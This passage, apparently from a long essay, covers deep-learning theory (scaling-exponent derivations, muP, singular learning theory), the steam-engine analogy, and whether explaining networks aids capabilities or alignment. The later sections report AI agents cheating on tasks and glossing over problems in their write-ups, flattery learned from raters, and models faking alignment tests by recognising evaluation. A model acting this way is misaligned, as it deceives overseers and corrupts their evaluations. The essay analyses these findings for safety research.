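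A fourth line of work concerns hyperparameters, and its best result is the rule for learning rates described below. The last line of work studies similarities between networks. Zhang and colleagues trained image generators with quite different designs and started them from the same random noise. The generators produced nearly identical pictures, which suggests that an explanation of what they learned need not depend on the details of each design. A broader claim, that the internal activity of all good networks is becoming alike, is less certain because the results depend on how researchers measure similarity.

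These results are explanations in the demanding sense, but most of them apply only to simplified networks or to one aspect of training. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice.

### Predicting a scaling exponent

Of their ten open problems, the one with the clearest test is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had to train many models and fit the exponents afterwards. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent for data from measurements of the text. Their argument has four steps:

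1. Tokens that are far apart have less to do with each other. The strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β.
2. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore use real correlations only up to the distance at which n^−β equals 1/√P, which is about P^(1/2β).
3. The more of the preceding text a model can use, the less uncertain the next token is. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its floor by about n^−γ.
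4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 shows that the loss above the floor should fall as P^(−γ/2β).

The team tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, where γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model should be able to use context 3.7 times as far back, and its loss above the floor should fall by about 35 percent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When the team trained transformers on larger and larger portions of each collection, the losses fell at about the predicted rates.

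This is the best answer so far to the complaint that scaling laws predict without explaining. But the prediction isn't made from the text alone. Nobody can count every possible context of even ten tokens, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Networks of several designs gave similar values, though, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The argument also relies on the assumption that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach, which should fail for shallow networks.

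A larger worry is scale, since the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of more than 100,000. The formula also covers only models whose performance is limited by data. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives curves for models limited by size that closely match results on real text, but its toy model predicts each token from only the one before.

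*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of language models fix the exponents, and that changes to the data or the design affect only the constants in front. Two collections of text can't settle this, because their predicted exponents, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, differ by only about 1.6 times their combined margin of error. A good test would use more collections with very different values of γ and β.

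Mathematicians who insist on full proofs are further behind. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), rigorous theory has only recently reached shallow networks that learn features, and researchers urgently need a theory of training repeatedly on the same text, as Slowrun entrants do.

### How muP chooses a learning rate

Theory has already saved engineers money in at least one case, the choice of a learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training fail. Laboratories can't afford to try many rates on a huge model, so they would like to find the best rate for a small model and use it for the large one.

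A learning rate tuned on a narrow network usually works badly when copied to a wider one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by training simple networks with widths from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across those widths, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

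To see why, take one unit in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the first and the last. It adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random numbers of size about 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times the size of one term, which makes y about 1 at any width. During training, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the inputs. The n changes therefore tend to push y the same way instead of cancelling, and y changes by about η × n.

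With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of about 1, one step changes y by about 0.26 at width 256 but by about 4.1 at width 4,096, so the wide network overshoots. To keep the change at 0.26, the engineer has to divide the learning rate by 4,096/256 = 16, which gives 0.0000625. In general, the learning rate for hidden layers should be inversely proportional to the width.

Dividing every learning rate by 16 would cause a different problem, because the first layer of a language model would hardly learn. That layer looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of adding up n inputs, so its changes don't grow with width and it doesn't need a lower rate. The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, therefore has a separate rule for each type of layer. The table shows how the settings change when a network becomes 16 times as wide.

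| Part of the network | Adam's learning rate under muP | Spread of starting weights under muP |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 16 | Divided by 4 |
| Output layer | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

Practitioners ordinarily leave all the learning rates unchanged and divide the spread of the output layer's starting weights by only 4. MuP also changes how attention scores scale, for a similar reason.

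These rules came from the research on infinitely wide networks. Yang and Hu had shown in 2021 that every sensible way of scaling a network leads to either lazy or rich training in the limit, and muP is the scaling that keeps every layer learning features. The 2022 paper was the fifth in its series and, by its own description, the first with a major practical benefit.

Yang and colleagues tested muP on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned the settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, using 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large one. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. But the settings weren't the only difference between the two runs. The rerun mistakenly used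 an older way of representing token positions, and the muP model used higher-precision arithmetic because training kept failing without it. A test on BERT, an earlier language model, had fewer complications. With muP, the largest version reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe, and copying the small model's settings without muP made training fail.

Many laboratories have since used muP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented models trained this way, and notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4 and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the muP paper. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funded the retreat where the learning-mechanics paper began, Simon compares muP to testing a small model of a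 bridge. Engineers can learn from such a test only if they know how stress and strain change with size.

### How far the theory of muP holds

Kosson and colleagues then found that the explanation for muP holds only at the start of training. They measured how closely the weight changes align with the inputs in language models of different widths. The alignment matches the theory at first but soon fades. The theory assumes practically infinite width, but in these experiments the layers had at most a few thousand inputs, while a batch had about a million tokens. Each weight change therefore combines contributions from many tokens, and most of it is interference for any one token.

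Once this happens, a wide network needs changes of the same relative size as a narrow one, so muP's lower learning rate should be too low. Weight decay corrects this. Later in training, the size of a step relative to the weights depends on √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is now the strength of the weight decay. If an engineer divides η by 16 and multiplies λ by 16, the product stays the same, so the relative steps return to their proper size. If λ stays fixed, the steps are a quarter of that size. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate carried over well only when weight decay rose as the learning rate fell. The usual PyTorch formula doesn't make that adjustment automatically.

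MuP therefore seems to help mainly by making the start of training gentler. Kosson's team got most of this benefit without muP by raising the learning rate exponentially from a low value. Lengthening the usual steady increase did not work.

Batch normalisation began as a useful method with a proposed explanation, whereas muP began as a theory. MuP made a correct, surprising and valuable prediction, but part of its reasoning holds only briefly during training. Judged by final loss alone, it would have looked like a complete success. Kosson's team found the problem because they measured the quantity the theory describes.

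Theorists are still extending muP. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) covers deeper networks and the Muon optimiser, and reports that learning rates carry over approximately between widths. But its tests left out weight decay, which Kosson's team found to matter most. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that also found muP works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust weight decay.

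muP's usefulness is also puzzling. The small model has to be large enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but small enough that its loss has not. If the loss had settled too, the big model would be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues could not explain why such a size exists. Later researchers found evidence that the best settings depend on a few summary statistics that settle quickly as width grows.

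### Replies to people who think theory is hopeless

MuP is the obvious counterexample to the claim that theory is useless. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's CTO, says in the Imbue interview that theory has had this reputation among practitioners for years. Simon replies that large labs now have teams studying how each hyperparameter should change with scale. When such a team finds that an exponent is 2, within the margin of error, there is often a good reason that a theorist can look for.

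A more serious objection is that clever people have tried for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues respond that deep learning's major successes are recent, that the field has attracted many more researchers, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they are hardly evidence of success. The group also addresses the objection that language models are too complicated, arguing that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole. MuP supports this because engineers can use it to set the learning rate, even though it doesn't explain anything a language model writes.

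Other sceptics say that what matters is a model's behaviour, or the structure of its data. The group accepts both points. It compares the study of behaviour to psychology, interpretability to biology, and learning mechanics to the physics that underlies both, and lists a theory of data among its open problems. The work by Cagnetta's team suggests that data and training are hard to separate anyway.

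The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. They give little evidence for the second reply, which is a forecast. Oversight is a better reason because people would still need it even if AI systems did all the research.

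### Singular learning theory

A second programme has a similar aim but different mathematics. Singular learning theory comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe, and some interpretability researchers use it to study how structure forms during training. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters. With n training examples, such a learner in effect prefers the region of parameters with the lowest value of

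n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the loss in that region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the region's solutions are. (This λ has nothing to do with curvature or weight decay.)

The formula predicts that a learner can switch suddenly from one solution to another as the number of examples grows. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower total, about 514 compared with 549. With 10,000, the complex one does, at about 4,892 compared with 5,018. The switch comes at around 3,200 examples.

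In 2023, Chen, Lau and colleagues worked out the competing solutions for a very small network and found that ordinary training passed through the same solutions, from simple ones with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. This is encouraging, but their analysis weighs all possible parameters, while ordinary training follows one path through them. Why the two should agree in large networks is still a conjecture. Simon and colleagues regard this research programme as pursuing their own goal with different tools.

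### Explaining things that rarely happen

Researchers who want to explain deep learning can also pick the wrong things to explain. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this complaint about three popular curiosities, including grokking, in which a network gets all its training examples right early but does badly on new ones until, much later, it suddenly improves on those too. The original papers on the three had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025, and 149 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 mentioned at least one of the phenomena.

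Grokking rarely affects people training useful models. Researchers see it mainly on small artificial tasks, and it weakens as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, they usually have to induce it by starting training with parameters much larger than normal.

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an explanation to show how little value one can have. They rounded a network's parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance in a published example of grokking and in one of double descent, in which performance improves, worsens, then improves again as the network grows. One could make up a story about hidden arithmetic in the training data to explain this, but nobody would learn anything from it.

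They want researchers to keep studying the curiosities, but to use them to test broad theories and to choose explanations partly by how useful they are likely to be. Work on grokking, one such curiosity, exposed a numerical flaw in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable version. They answer the objection that nobody can foresee what will be useful by arguing that a rough guess is still better than chance.

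Usefulness may be the wrong filter, though. Researchers can reject the prime-number theory without it, because the theory would presumably fail the first time someone used it to predict a new case. Explanations that are true and predictive but seem unimportant are harder cases, and people are bad at judging them. For example, nobody can build an infinitely wide network, yet studying such networks led to muP. Jeffares and van der Schaar could fairly answer that this was a broad theory of the kind they favour. Simon and colleagues give newcomers nearly the opposite advice, which is to set benchmarks aside and not force an engineering benefit into a scientific paper.

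Diaz-Rodriguez, who wants the field to judge ideas instead of scores, is as critical of theorists as of people who chase benchmarks. Theorists prove results about idealised networks but often don't say what those results predict for real ones. The theory of lazy training is an exception. It implies that a real network should behave like its simplified, linear version early in training, and that the match should be closer in wider networks and fade as the network learns features. Lee and colleagues tested this on image networks and found the predicted match early in training.

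Diaz-Rodriguez also works through a hypothetical study of "topic inertia", the idea that a language model stays closer to its prompt's topic when the prompt is longer. The imagined researchers give several models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and measure how similar the continuations are. Similarity should rise with prompt length for transformers but not for an older type of network without attention, and a flat line for transformers would refute the idea.

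This design is clear and easy to run, but its prediction is weak. A longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so almost any competent model should keep to the topic better, whatever happens inside its attention layers. The older network may show no trend because it is a worse model. By contrast, Cagnetta's team predicted a slope of 0.185, which few rival theories would produce by accident. To reward ideas instead of scores, journals and conferences would have to favor risky predictions over safe ones, and reviewers would have to judge how risky each prediction is.

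### Steam engines and thermodynamics

The history of the steam engine is the best argument against the claim that well-defined targets displace understanding. LeCun mentioned it in the alchemy dispute, and Simon and colleagues cite it as a case where technology led to a science that explained far more than engines.

Steam engineers tried to improve a measure called the duty, which was how many pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. Around 1770, John Smeaton greatly improved the duty of the standard engine by changing one part at a time on a test engine. James Watt and Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of the value of the coal their engines saved, so they and their customers had to measure the savings. From 1811, *Lean's Engine Reporter* published the duty of engines in Cornwall every month, much like a leaderboard. The average duty roughly tripled by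 the 1840s, through higher pressures, better insulation and many small adjustments.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took up a different question in 1824: whether any engine, using any fluid, could keep improving for ever. Carnot concluded that there is a limit and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

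1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/423, or 26 percent. A typical Cornish engine of the 1840s managed around 6 percent. Engineers could not have found that ceiling in a table of past results.

Several things made this possible. The contest supplied data, instruments and a reason to care about the answer. The duty compared work with fuel, and the theory turned out to need work and heat. Scientists already had thermometers, gas laws and ways of measuring heat. Engineers had the indicator, a device that records the pressure in a cylinder as the piston moves, although Boulton and Watt had kept it secret for years. In 1834 Émile Clapeyron used diagrams of that kind to put Carnot's argument into mathematics.

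But it did not reward the person who found the answer. Carnot had no engine to sell, and his book attracted little notice for a decade. The book also relied on the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s, which grew partly out of comparing the duty of electric motors with that of Cornish engines, helped overturn that theory. Around 1850, nearly 140 years after Thomas Newcomen's first engine, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, who both held academic posts, combined Joule's results with Carnot's.

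A contest over a number can lead to a deep theory, so targets don't always favor engineering over understanding. But the example doesn't show that such contests usually lead to theory. Practical success can come long before an explanation, as it did with steel, which people made well for many centuries before chemists discovered in the 1780s that carbon distinguishes it from iron.

Deep learning has some of the same advantages. Loss seems to be a quantity that a theory can use, since Cagnetta's team used the statistics of text to derive how it falls. Researchers can measure far more inside a network than Watt could inside a cylinder. Many of the people working on learning mechanics have university posts and no model to sell. The records are less of an advantage, because everything from the speedrun is public but the large laboratories do not publish all of their work.

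The duty also didn't measure the risk of a boiler explosion. Engineers raised the duty partly by using steam at higher pressure, which made explosions more dangerous, but the contest to save coal gave nobody much reason to study explosions. In 1830, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began a long series of experiments on why boilers explode, and the US Treasury paid for them.

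## Whether understanding would speed up or slow down capability gains

An explanation of why neural networks behave as they do might help make AI systems both safer and more capable, just as knowing why boilers explode lets an engineer build a safer engine or run the same engine at a higher pressure. Anyone who wants such explanations for safety therefore has to ask how much they would add to capabilities, and how soon. Past capability gains are a reasonable place to start, since much of that progress came without such explanations.

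### What made training cheaper between 2012 and 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that new methods had made language-model pre-training about 22,000 times as compute-efficient over these eleven years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that figure by experiment. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older equivalents, one at a time, including the normalisation, the optimiser and the representation of token order. After each change, they measured how much more computation the network needed to reach a fixed loss.

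Most of the newer parts improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for changes the team didn't test, such as better text, raise the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

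The team found most of the missing factor by training networks of different sizes. The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows, so the transformer's advantage also grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In general, if the loss above the floor falls with computation C as C^−a for the old method and C^−b for the new one, the gain in efficiency grows as C^(1 − a/b). If a is three quarters of b (an invented figure), each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 32.

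Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of computation used for a leading model in 2023. The shares in the table are calculated using logarithms, as in the speedrun grading.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
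| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This is a long extrapolation, because their largest network had only 29 million parameters. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. LSTMs may perform better than this result suggests, because hardly anyone has tried to scale them carefully. The team notes that researchers long considered a simpler optimiser much worse than Adam for transformers, until better tuning nearly closed the gap.

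The study doesn't address whether the two big changes came from understanding or from trial and error, and neither description fits their history very well. The transformer's designers had reasons for their choices in 2017. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits GPUs, whereas an LSTM reads one token at a time, and attention connects distant tokens directly. But these reasons did not predict that the loss would fall faster with scale, which is where most of the 352 comes from. The Chinchilla advice came from careful measurement that exposed a flaw in an earlier experiment, so it reflects understanding only in the predictive sense.

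The small changes look more like tinkering. Noam Shazeer, who also helped design the transformer, introduced one of them, SwiGLU, in a 2020 paper. He did not explain why it works and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now part of the modern transformer, and it later produced the largest step in the Slowrun's 15-minute track.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments, so a laboratory discovers its value only after spending heavily. A theory that predicted a new design's scaling exponent would spare the laboratory that expense, but it would have to account for the network's design as well as the training text. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that a network's design affects only the constants, not the exponent. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a transformer without its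 post-2017 improvements had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, but it is much harder to reconcile with the difference between LSTMs and transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the same data, in which researchers may have found methods that yield gains at large scale because they were building larger models. If so, the data reflect what researchers looked for, and a different search might have found large gains that need no extra computation.

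### Whether capabilities would come first

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects a science of AI to increase the power of AI systems well before anyone can use it to align them. The argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* goes roughly like this:

1. A trained network probably runs on a tangle of coincidences and makeshift tricks, as old software and living bodies do.
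2. Researchers have to see that tangle to learn what the network is really aiming at.
3. A tangle wastes effort and causes errors, so people who can see it can also make the network more capable.
4. Wasteful parts are easier to spot than misdirected aims, so the first big gains will be in capability.

Soares concludes that "alignment will always be in catch-up mode". But Soares also thinks that people have little hope of aligning AI systems smarter than themselves without a science of AI, and so recommends that the world stop building more capable systems. The fallback is to make AI a science again, which works only if something prevents people from using the science to build dangerous systems first.

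The third step is the weakest. In an online exchange about weight-sparse models, one participant hoped that a readable version of GPT-3 or GPT-4 would make it obvious how to train much better models, by building the important parts of its structure into them by hand. In the best case, the model would separate cleanly into a world model, a planner and a slot for a goal. Engineers could then enlarge the world model and insert any goal they wanted. The participant also saw a danger that people might get the extra capability before they understood enough to use it safely.

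A member of the team that built the weight-sparse models argued that even someone who fully understood a GPT model would probably not find big savings in computation, and that the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would save vastly more. The researcher's reason was that reducing the computation used in training requires understanding at a different level from predicting how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The first requires knowing how parameters respond to updates, while the second requires knowing what the model has learned.

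MuP and Muon both drew on theories of training and saved computation, but neither helps explain what a model has learned. The best example of a speedup from studying what models learn is the speedrun's record 34, which came from a study of attention heads and gained little speed for the work involved.

At least one finding about the inside of networks has had a larger effect on design. Researchers at Anthropic had identified induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) built a small artificial task to test this ability. State-space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts, did badly on it, so they designed a new layer, H3, that could do it. A network that combined H3 with two layers of attention reached a perplexity 1.0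 lower than a transformer's on web text. The discovery helped them choose which ability to test, and they could then improve the design against a score.

Some evidence supports Soares's ordering, but through a different mechanism from the one in the argument. Nobody has yet made a large model more capable by working out how it operates internally. Theories of training, however, have made training cheaper, and so far they have helped much less with identifying models' goals. The weight-sparse researcher's reply is also partly a forecast, because nobody has fully understood even a small language model and then tried to improve it.

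A reader of Soares's essay objects to its history. The essay describes AI as having been a science in the days before it worked well, but in the reader's view a theory's reputation then depended mostly on who had proposed it. The reader also takes issue with people who present the Wright brothers as having solved control before they worried about power. By this account, the brothers mostly worked at building better gliders. They found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved the steering problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. (One of the figures they had to correct went back to John Smeaton, the steam engineer.)

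If AI is similar, alignment researchers need capable systems to work on, and holding capabilities back would also delay alignment. But the Wrights could crash a glider and build another, whereas Soares worries about a system that could do irreparable harm the first time a theory of its behaviour turned out to be wrong. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed every test for a very long time, but its predictions would be wrong for a craft travelling close to the speed of light.

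### Research that serves both purposes

Richard Ngo thinks research shouldn't be sorted into safety and capabilities by its effects, because the effects are so hard to foresee. He lists safety work that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on the method, which then made language models far more useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

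That case shows that safety research can raise capabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether explaining models would. Engineers could train a model on people's preferences without knowing what happens inside it. The raters' approval was another target to optimize, and one side effect is the flattery that Nguyen complains about.

Ngo would instead favour research that focuses on a model's worst possible behaviour or tries to explain its cognition. Most machine-learning research tries to improve average performance, and Ngo expects commercial pressure to keep it that way. Ngo also makes a distinction much like the weight-sparse researcher's, predicting that most work on explaining optimisers will mainly produce better optimisers.

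Basic science fits awkwardly into this debate, as the discussion that followed shows. One participant proposed classifying research by its purpose, so that alignment research is whatever people do in order to align AI. Ngo asked how this would classify the work of someone who just wants to know how neural networks work. The participant said it would be basic science, which is fine, but it would be better if the person switched to alignment. Ngo cited Chris Olah, who seems to have an unusually strong interest in networks for their own sake and who, in Ngo's opinion, has done more for alignment than almost anyone. A third participant found Olah's work interesting but thought it was about as relevant to alignment as the work of the top capabilities researchers.

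These people are all concerned about advanced AI, but they disagree about whether the best-known attempt to explain neural networks helps address that concern. A funder who pays only for alignment may consider a general science of deep learning too indirect, and a company that wants efficiency can usually get it more cheaply by other means. Research into explaining neural networks could therefore be underfunded even if both would eventually benefit from it.

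### Why capability is easier to score than alignment

Another argument is that scores help capabilities much more than they help alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 LessWrong post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this argument, starting from the observation that training environments are never quite what their designers think they are. The data contain errors, the code has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered.

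General capability survives mistakes in training because almost every task rewards it. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records and loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still learn a lot. Far fewer tasks reward good values. If human raters reward agreeable answers slightly more than sincere ones, a model that cares about sincerity will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will favour the second.

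The post also argues that capable models correct their own mistakes but have no reason to correct their values. Suppose a flaw in the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. Eventually the model uses such an answer in a bridge calculation, the simulated bridge behaves absurdly, and the model traces the error. Now suppose that training has taught it to want people to become psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but nothing in the outside world will show that the desire is wrong. Whether the model tries to change it depends on what else the model wants.

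Cheating on a well-guarded mathematics test takes skill, so even a score obtained that way reflects some ability. A model can cheat on an alignment test just by predicting what its examiners want to see. Researchers can therefore use imperfect scores to improve capabilities, but they have no alignment score that remains as useful when models cheat.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that overlook problems or cheat without making this clear in their write-ups. They do this mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, fall outside ordinary software engineering, or can't easily be checked by a program. This pattern would be expected if training had improved behaviour mainly where somebody could score it. But models also fail on hard tasks for ordinary reasons, and the observations come from people's experience of using the models rather than from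 a controlled comparison.

One objection to the argument is that a language model must already represent what people value fairly well, because it needs to do so to predict what they write. Alignment would then mean connecting the model's behaviour to that representation. Greater sample efficiency would help, because if a model needed only a few hundred examples of good conduct, people could check every one for mistakes, which they can't do with millions. On this view, one of the field's well-scoped objectives would be good for alignment. The reply is that a model can represent what people value without acting on it, and that getting it to act on those values is the hard part.

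Other researchers argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. Part of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise future systems. Errors in a model's values matter less if people keep correcting them, and the Goodfire argument mostly concerns cases where supervision stops or misses something. Another critic points out that nobody could have proved in advance that predicting text would produce general abilities. Someone who rejected every plan that relies on unexplained generalisation would have had to reject language models too.

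The asymmetry also isn't fixed. Anthropic's researchers corrected a misleading test result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the model's internal representation of being tested, so understanding one thing about the model's internals gave them a more accurate score. If any model that knows what the evaluators want can fake an alignment metric, then looking inside the model is one of the few ways to improve the metric. Such work could make explanation more valuable to alignment than to capabilities, where simpler scores already work well enough.

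### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

This is becoming more urgent because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much difference that makes. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

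The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a lower figure, 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

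Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the rate would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

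Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, other developers could speed up their own research by learning how Anthropic did it. But the public can't tell whether AI mostly helped the company run more experiments or understand their results.

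Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

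Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. The statement accompanied Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and more investment in the organisation.

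A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers any help AI systems give in designing, training or debugging their successors. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing a lot of work that people used to do while the overall rate stays the same, for instance because progress is getting harder. An interview also has a looser standard of evidence than a safety report. Two leading laboratories have measured their own acceleration and got different answers, so it would be unwise to treat a doubling as the pace of the whole field.

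### Whether automation favours what can be scored

METR's main result is about well-specified tasks, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica points out that this makes it hard to tell how far the result applies to messier work. Explaining why a network behaves as it does is one example of such work. A laboratory could double its speed on the index while learning no more than before about how its models work, and the index would not show this.

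There is reason to expect automation to help more with improving scores than with understanding. An agent can test a small change, read the loss and try again without asking anybody, as agents do on the speedrun, but it is much harder for an agent to tell whether an explanation is any good. To use invented figures, suppose a small change once took 16 hours of work and an explanatory study took 160, and agents cut these to 2 and 80. A study used to take as much work as 10 small changes and now takes as much as 40. A team that cared only about the target would do fewer studies relative to small changes than before, even though each study takes half as much work as it used to.

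Two things could instead make understanding more useful for capability gains. Agents that test thousands of small changes will use up the easy ones sooner, and then an explanation may be the most efficient way to find more. Computation may also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if there is enough computation to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent methods and still have to wait for more chips. If small experiments can't identify the methods that will work best at large scale, and large experiments are scarce, a theory that can predict them becomes more valuable.

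Parts of explanation can also be scored. Computers can check proofs, so AI systems could help theorists a great deal with the mathematics of idealised networks. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave the same way, and some of those also give clear answers. Anyone who can train a few small transformers can check the scaling exponents that Cagnetta's team predicted. An agent could make and test hundreds of predictions like those, but it might choose easy ones, just as agents on the speedrun prefer adjusting settings to trying new algorithms.

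To find out whether AI is also speeding up explanation, researchers would have to measure explanation separately. They could count the successful predictions that were published before an experiment and that rival theories would get wrong, and see whether that number is rising. Soares suggests two demanding tests of whether people understand a model. The first is whether they can write by hand a program that does something only a trained network could do before, and the second is whether they can identify the model's strange failures before anyone stumbles on them. The work on the bracket circuit in a weight-sparse model passed a small version of the second test. If agents could do the same for thousands of circuits, and people could follow the results, that would be good evidence of faster explanation.

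Another measure would be the time between a method's adoption and a tested explanation of it. Batch normalisation appeared in 2015, and in 2018 researchers showed that the usual explanation was probably wrong. The paper that made muP practical came out in 2022, and in 2025 Kosson's team found that part of muP's theory holds only early in training. Muon has been in use since October 2024, but its theory still doesn't explain why a limit on stretching is the right constraint for a language model.
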